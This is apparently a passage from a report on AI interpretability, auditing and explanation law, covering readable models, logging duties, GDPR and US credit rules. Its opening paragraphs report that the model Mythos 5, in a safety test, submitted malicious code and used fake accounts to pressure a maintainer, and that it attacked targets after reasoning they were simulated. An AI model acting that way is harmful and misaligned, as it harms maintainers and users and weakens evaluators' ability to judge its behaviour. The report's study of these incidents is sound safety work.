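A separate incident occurred in July, during a security test for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

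At first, the institute was more careful than Anthropic had been about saying what the model believed. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the institute's researchers as not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". To investigate, they then rebuilt the test as a simulation, where they could repeat it safely and question the model along the way.

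Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that agree with Anthropic's on the main point. They found that the model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is a test.

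This advice is hard to apply to simulated tests, where the model is right that nothing is real. In a simulation that Anthropic built for its September assessment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behave better. Training may have improved them, or they may be better at recognising tests. Their chains of thought can't settle this, because it is also unclear how reliable they are when they write about tests.

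METR is also investigating the four incidents that Anthropic reported. Their agreement initially ran for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December 2026. Anthropic has released the transcript of the PyPI run, including what Mythos 5 wrote before each action, so that others can check its analysis. But the evidence that overturned the July diagnosis came mainly from running the model again, which most readers can't do.

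## Models built to be readable

All the methods so far try to explain an unreadable model after training. The alternative is to train a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) for using such models wherever a mistake could seriously harm someone, as in bail, medicine and credit.

### The case against explaining afterwards

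Rudin's first objection is that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, a bank could discard the model and use the explanation instead. If it matches the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a wrong explanation, and nobody knows which applicants they are.

Even if a simple model's outputs match those of the model it imitates, the two may rely on different facts. COMPAS is a secret commercial formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS and depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts that correlate with race, such as age. In that case ProPublica's explanation would be false, though COMPAS's scores could still be unfair.

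COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73%. Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that a program found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On these data it was about as accurate as COMPAS. The program searches for the list that minimises

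$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, it adds a fourth rule only if that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The result looks like the five-line loan program, although nobody wrote its rules by hand.

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts, and calls the common assumption otherwise a myth. Her reason, which she presents as a conjecture, is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. Having many such models is the Rashomon effect again, but here it helps. Finding the simple model can still take a lot of computation and expertise.

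Readable models are also harder to sell, because a company can charge for every prediction from a secret formula but not for three printed rules. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

### A sum of curves

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to predict loan defaults with an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in accuracy between the readable and the opaque entries.

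The team's entry was an additive model. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + f_3(\text{missed}) + f_4(\text{years}).$$

Training chooses the starting value $\beta_0$ and the shape of each curve. For the refused applicant, the bank might read these values off the curves:

| Part of the score | Applicant's value | Points |
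|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 2.00 |
| Income | 30,000 | 0.20 |
| Debt | 15,000 | −0.70 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.35 |
| Years at address | 4 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.45 |

The probability of repayment is $1/(1+e^{-1.45}) = 0.81$. The cut-off of 0.90 corresponds to a score of about 2.20, so the applicant's score of 1.45 is 0.75 too low. If the debt curve is −0.30 at a debt of 12,000 and 0.10 at 8,000, paying the debt down to 12,000 raises the score only to 1.85. Paying it down to 8,000 raises it to 2.25, which is enough.

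Shapley values could not reliably support this advice, because they leave out the shape of the curve. The points in the table are the model's actual calculation. An entry's sign still depends on a convention, since one could raise a whole curve and lower the starting value by the same amount without changing any prediction. But the applicant needs only the difference between two places on a curve, which stays the same.

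The most widely used version is Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from many small decision trees. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes other versions that use a small neural network for each curve. The method that produces a curve can be complicated, but the curve can always be shown on a graph because it has only one input.

Recent tests on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine alternatives. In the main comparison, it scored 0.8430, while the best alternative, a large pretrained model called TabICL, scored 0.8440. It took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a GPU. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation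 Models* (2026) found that, on a collection of regression problems, explainable boosting machines ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular opaque method, on average. However, they trailed the best opaque models, so readable models often match the accuracy of opaque ones, but not always.

The gap exists partly because a plain sum can't make debt matter more for people with low incomes. Developers can add a term for a pair of inputs, which a person can read as a coloured map, but 30 inputs have 435 possible pairs. *BAM* (2026) uses just 15 two-input terms and was about as accurate as models with one curve per input. On some data sets it came close to models that also include pairs. Terms with three or more inputs might improve accuracy, but nobody can plot them on a page.

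Correlated inputs also remain a problem, because two equally accurate additive models could divide the points between debt and missed payments quite differently. Neither model's table of points would show what causes people to default.

### Pictures that resemble other pictures

A curve for each pixel would be useless, because one pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin's group added a layer of prototypes to the end of an ordinary network. The prototypes are parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the new photograph with the prototypes and chooses the species using a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

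The similarities determine the answer, which is an advantage over a saliency map. But ordinary network layers calculate the similarities, so a person can see that the network matched two throats without knowing whether it matched them by colour, texture or lighting.

### Named concepts and what leaks past them

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a network that scores its input on concepts chosen by people, then uses those scores to produce a decision. The bank could train one to score each application letter for "steady income", "recent hardship" and "other debts", and base the decision on a weighted sum of the three scores. Training penalises both wrong decisions and wrong concept scores, so somebody has to label the concepts in the training letters.

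The scores can encode information that their names don't mention. Suppose foreign applicants in the bank's records repaid slightly less often. Training can then improve the final decisions by lowering foreign applicants' "steady income" score from 0.90 to 0.80, which makes that score slightly less accurate. If the weight is 3, each of them loses 0.3 points. The explanation would correctly report that "steady income" contributed 0.3 less, but the real reason would be nationality. Researchers call this leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Rounding each score to yes or no would limit leakage but also discard useful information. An auditor could test for leakage by changing only the nationality in a letter and checking whether the "steady income" score changes.

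A short list of concepts also can't capture everything that a language model needs to write text. Later versions therefore add an unnamed channel for the rest, which gives the model an open way around its concepts. In Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs, the score of each possible token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. Anyone with the model can calculate how large this remainder is for a particular word. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of text with them.

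In the company's own tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow across a thousandfold range of computation. This is the strongest evidence so far that a fairly large language model can keep a readable part.

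Steerling-8B's training also helps with input attribution. The model learned by filling in masked words, so masking a word to see whether it mattered gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. But only the last step is readable, because an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, still calculates the concept scores. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

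### A decision tree that copies an agent

For reinforcement learning, a common readable policy is a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "is the debt above 12,000?" that ends in an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a neural network first and had a tree copy it. Their method, VIPER, repeats four steps:

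1. Let the current policy play, starting with the network and afterwards using the latest tree.
2. Record which action the network would take in each situation that comes up.
3. Give more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to all the situations collected so far.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would never get into. The weight in step 3 is

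$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the future reward expected from following the network's policy minus the reward expected after the worst possible action. In Pong, the worst move might cost 0.1 points while the ball is far away and 2 points when it is about to pass the paddle. The second situation then counts 20 times as much.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | Perfect score, like the network |
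| Simplified Pong | 31 | Perfect score, like the network |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | Perfect score, like the network |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 points; the network got 4,189 |

Without the weighting, the Pong tree needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. These trees were at most 16 levels deep, so a person could trace any move in 16 comparisons or fewer.

The simplified game shows why checking a policy helps. The 31-node tree got a perfect average score over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then translated the tree and the rules of the game into a logical formula and used a program to search for any starting position from which the tree could lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. After they added one question to the tree, the program proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.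 The original network did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others.

People can't always understand a tree, even if anyone can check it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees are too deep for people to work through themselves, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that smaller trees could do as well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the copy plays badly if no tree can imitate the network closely. The Pong tree also received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. To play from the screen, it would need another program, probably a neural network, to find the ball.

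The bank would have to make its decisions with the tree to benefit from this. If it kept the network and used the tree only to explain decisions, the tree would be the imperfect copy that Rudin warns about.

### Networks with most weights held at zero

OpenAI has also tried to make the inside of a language model readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code so that most of their weights were zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and usually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow.

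They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

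A circuit for closing nested lists gave a better test of whether the researchers had understood the model. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made the predicted mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because GPUs are built for tables of numbers with few zeros. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.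 Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce leading models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. Changing the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model then changed the ordinary model's answer as expected, though they tried this on only two tasks.

The search for circuits can give misleading results. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then set a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned such a rule. Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and in the full model. Drori attributes these problems to the search rather than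 to sparse training. Setting the nodes outside the circuit to zero, rather than to their average values, may have made them worse. The prediction about long lists is stronger evidence than a small circuit because Gao and colleagues tested it on the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else repaired at most 25%. On new text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparsity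 helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Another successor limits how many neurons can be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that most of its neurons have a single meaning and that a moderately wider model can make up for extreme sparsity. If that holds for much larger models, limiting active neurons could be more efficient than removing weights.

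### Robots that record their reasons

A system can also keep its neural networks and write down how it uses their results. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that plans with logical rules. When asked why it had picked up a blue block, the robot could answer that it needed the orange block underneath. To explain a belief, its software finds the rule that produced the belief, then the rules that established that rule's conditions, and so on back to the starting facts.

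*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a framework that has warehouse robots routinely keep such records. Its four layers identify objects and link them to sensor readings, estimate what is happening, choose an action, and check the result. In one example, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. The record gave a collision risk of 0.70 and showed that the robot would only have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

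Temel tested TRACE on 500 simulated decision cycles, 100 in each of five scenarios. On average, the records linked 98.6% of the factors in a decision to sensor evidence, and 98.1% of decisions had a recorded action, alternatives and rationale, although Temel also reports 23 incomplete records, which would make the second figure 95.4%. Temel deliberately corrupted some links and cut off some rationales in the simulation, so the results depend heavily on the chosen failure rates. Both measures also check only whether an entry exists, so a robot that logged the same false rationale every time would score 100% on the second.

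The paper rates LIME at 25–30% and SHAP at 30–35% for links to evidence, and both at zero for the continuity of their records. Temel estimated these figures from the methods' designs, without running them. LIME and SHAP score the inputs to a single prediction and were not designed to keep a log, but saving their scores in every cycle would make the record continuous. TRACE can record that a laser scan led to the label "pedestrian", but not how a neural network derived the label from the scan. An investigator might want input scores for that step and TRACE for everything after it.

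So far TRACE has run only in simulation, where it added about 0.12 milliseconds to each decision. Storage could be a bigger problem, since Temel estimates that 100,000 robots, each making ten decisions a second, would produce more than 30 petabytes of records in six months before compression. The approach also works only if the recorded comparison actually selects the action. If a language model chose the action and filled in the rationale itself, the record would be no more reliable than the model's chain of thought.

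## What auditors and laws can demand

Under both EU and US law, a bank may use the network even if an equally accurate readable model exists, although Rudin proposed banning opaque models in such cases. The bank must keep records about the network and tell refused applicants something about the decision.

### Logs and documents under the AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit. Some duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, and others on the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own network has both sets of duties.

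Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people notice new risks or substantial changes and monitor how the system runs. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* shows that the Act lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. The Act has no such list for credit, so the bank has to work out what to log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* suggests giving each data set and training run a unique identifier, so that engineers can trace a fault back to the data.

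Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, and Springlex (2024) gives the same minimum for deployers. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes into use, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If someone contests a decision after a year, the description of how the system was built should therefore still exist, but the log of the decision may not. Financial institutions must keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, so a bank may have to keep them for more than six months.

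The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and where its training data came from. This would include the bank's choice to predict repayment rather than profit, which nobody could recover from the weights. The Act does not require this documentation to give reasons for individual outputs. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain that output, but only "where applicable", which seems to leave room for systems that have no such ability.

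### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the stand-alone systems.

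The official text on EUR-Lex also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use on the starting date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank puts its network into service on 1 December 2027 and never changes its design significantly, the high-risk rules might never apply to it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

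Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that problems with technical standards helped cause the delay. Standards matter because a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Two of them concern logging:

- ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. A vote on the draft ended on 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026). StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists a German version of the European final draft as a current project. The standard describes what logging systems should be able to do and how to structure the information, and is meant for use alongside a risk management system.
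- prEN 18229-1 is a European draft written for the AI Act. It covers logging together with transparency and human oversight.

A standard format would make it easier for an auditor to compare the logs of different banks.

### What a refused customer can ask in Europe

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet objected that this was a trade secret.

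The Court ruled that customers can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that it could be enough to tell customers to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

The bank therefore can't comply by sending the applicant 10,701 weights. But it could run the network again with a debt of 12,000 and report the answer, which doesn't require understanding the weights.

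A company also can't refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If a person plays a larger part in the decision, Article 86 of the AI Act may apply instead. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation, because it excludes cases that other EU law already covers.

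*Article 86*, as currently published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could answer that an employee refused the loan because the predicted probability of repayment was 0.81 and the bank requires 0.90. The text does not make clear whether the bank must also explain why the system predicted 0.81.

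It is also unclear when this right begins. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone the chapter containing it. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an applicant may have trouble using the right before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the bank to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so the bank can't just cite its cut-off of 0.90. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from this duty.

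According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter could just say "debt". The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary describes two ways to find the main reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. The table applies both comparisons to the additive loan model, with invented averages.

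| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Debt | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| Missed payments | −0.35 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| Years at address | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 | 0.10 | +0.20 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost most on debt and then on the missed payment. Only the missed payment counted against them in a comparison with all applicants, so the bank could use that comparison to leave debt out of the letter, even though paying the debt down to 8,000 would get the applicant the loan.

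The additive model at least gives each factor points that the bank can compare. For the network, the bank would first have to estimate each factor's contribution, for example with Shapley values, and another method might rank a different factor first.

### Records that show tampering

All these rules rely on the company's own records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer takes a mortgage the chatbot recommended, and the bank later finds that it was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model the customer used, what instructions and settings it had, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies, this information is scattered across training logs, configuration files and emails.

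The paper proposes a single chronological record of people's decisions and technical events. When the bank chooses a model, it would record the exact version, the source, the licence, the intended and excluded uses, and the person responsible. It would then record the data used for further training, the test results and their limits, and any waiver that let the project continue despite an unmet requirement. In a second example, a hospital investigating an AI system that drafts medical notes also needs to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any changes, so that it can tell whether they were really checking them.

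A common way to make tampering visible is to link the entries in a chain. For each entry $e_i$, software calculates a fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(e_i,\ h_{i-1}).$$

If someone changes entry 40 of 1,000, its fingerprint no longer matches, and recalculating it changes the fingerprints of all 960 later entries. An outside auditor who has kept a copy of the final fingerprint can therefore detect the change. But the chain does not reveal an entry that was false from the start or an approval that nobody recorded.

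### Decisions that pass through several companies

In the Austrian case, the phone company refused the contract based on an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The phone company's own log would have shown little more than the result it received. Singh, Cobbe and Norval use the term decision provenance for a record that follows a decision across organizations, including its inputs and its effects on later decisions. For a loan, the record might cover a credit agency's data, the model a bank bought from a software company, the bank's refusal, and a later decision by another lender that sees the refusal on the applicant's file.

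Under the AI Act text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its obligations. The rule exempts free open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose AI models.

Even with such an agreement, investigators need to be able to match the companies' records. If the supplier logs "version 4.2" and the bank logs "production model", an investigator can't be sure that both entries refer to the same weights. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* therefore recommends shared identifiers and a common event format, so that each company can keep its own part of the record and still link it to the others.

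### Where the trace of X's feed broke off

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from a company's own code. X, formerly Twitter, has voluntarily published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' feeds. Bekavac and Mayer studied the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They recorded 13 dead ends, where the code depended on something that X had not published.

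The table traces one post through the system. The post is a reply from someone who pays for a blue checkmark and whom the viewer does not follow.

| Step | What the code shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the post | The system combines about 35 sources | Which sources are switched on |
| Checking its age | The system drops posts older than 48 hours | Nothing |
| Scoring it | A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies | The model and the real weight of each kind |
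| Adjusting the score | The score falls for replies and for posts from outside the viewer's network | The real size of each reduction |
| Filtering | Four filters can remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, violent, gory or adult | Grok's instructions, and whether the filters are on |

If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of each kind of engagement and $w_k$ is its weight, the adjusted score with the published default reductions is

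$$0.75 \times 0.75 \times \sum_k w_k p_k = 0.5625 \sum_k w_k p_k.$$

But every weight in the published code defaults to zero, which would give every post a score of zero. X sets the real weights elsewhere, so an auditor can see which kinds of engagement the system predicts but not how much each one counts toward a post's score.

Some of the code was less informative in 2025 than in 2023. The 2023 code multiplied the score of a paying user's post by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 version, these boosts are gone or can no longer run. The ranking model instead receives the writer's checkmark status as an input, so paying could raise or lower a post's score by an unknown amount.

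Grok can also label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment. But the system can log how many posts of each kind it showed to a given user. The release doesn't show whether X has turned this logging on or what else might use the logs.

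They also checked whether the live system could reach each piece of code. Old files contained 36 references to settings that no longer exist in the release. These looked like dead ends, but they belonged to code that the 2025 feed does not run. Without this check, they would have reported mechanisms that X had stopped using.

Bekavac and Mayer argue that even publishing Grok's instructions and weights would not make its labels reproducible, because a second run might label the same post differently. This seems too pessimistic, since software that fixes the order of additions in the model's arithmetic can make a rerun produce the same label. Auditors may not need reruns at all, because X stores each label, and an auditor with access to them could see what the filters acted on.

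More seriously, outsiders can't confirm that X runs the published code. The study also did not cover the rewritten version that X published in January 2026, so its findings may not apply to the current feed.

### How much access an audit needs

Most auditors have the opposite problem, because they can send questions to a system but can't see its code. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is too little. They distinguish three kinds of access:

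| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs |
| White-box | The weights and internal values, including the ability to change them |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results |

With black-box access, an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and usually can't find out why a failure happened. White-box access lets the auditor use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, change internal values, or train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appear, such as the cybersecurity knowledge that some models seemed to have forgotten.

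White-box access lets auditors run better tests, but it does not guarantee a correct answer, because they still have to choose the right tests. Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5 and still had to withdraw its first diagnosis.

Developers object that outside access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. Platforms also have reason to keep their moderation rules secret, because spammers could use them to avoid the filters. These are good arguments against publishing everything, but much weaker arguments against showing the same material to a few auditors. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents relies on a voluntary agreement of this kind.

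Some laws can compel access. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to non-public data, which may include code, from very large platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to explain their AI systems and provide access to them. The office can appoint independent auditors to help. Companies that disobey certain orders face penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers cover AI systems within very large platforms and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That probably includes X's use of Grok, but not the bank's loan network, which national authorities would supervise. Under Article 74, these authorities can examine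 the training data of high-risk systems, but they can demand the source code only if they need it and other tests are not enough.

### Complying without knowing the reason

A bank could fully meet the logging and documentation duties without knowing why its network rejected any applicant, and an auditor who confirmed the records were accurate and complete wouldn't know either.

The duties to explain are harder to meet, but they also leave part of the decision unexplained. Networks A and B had identical scores for the applicant's debt, so a US letter could give "debt" as the main reason for either network's refusal. If the bank instead followed the EU Court's suggestion and reported what would happen with a debt of 12,000, it would say that network A would approve the loan and network B would still refuse it. The European answer is more useful to the applicant, but the bank still wouldn't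 know why network B penalises the smaller debt.

On a strict reading, the GDPR requires companies to disclose the principles they actually applied, and Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually used. A bank that can't identify these and sends a plausible guess is arguably breaking the law. But the applicant sees only the letter and can't tell a guess from a faithful explanation.

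A bank can name a factor that its model used without giving the real reason for a refusal. In the concept model whose "steady income" score also encoded nationality, "income" would be such a factor. Discrimination law might still forbid the refusal, but someone would first have to discover the problem, and an outside auditor could test for it only if the bank or a regulator gave them access to the model.
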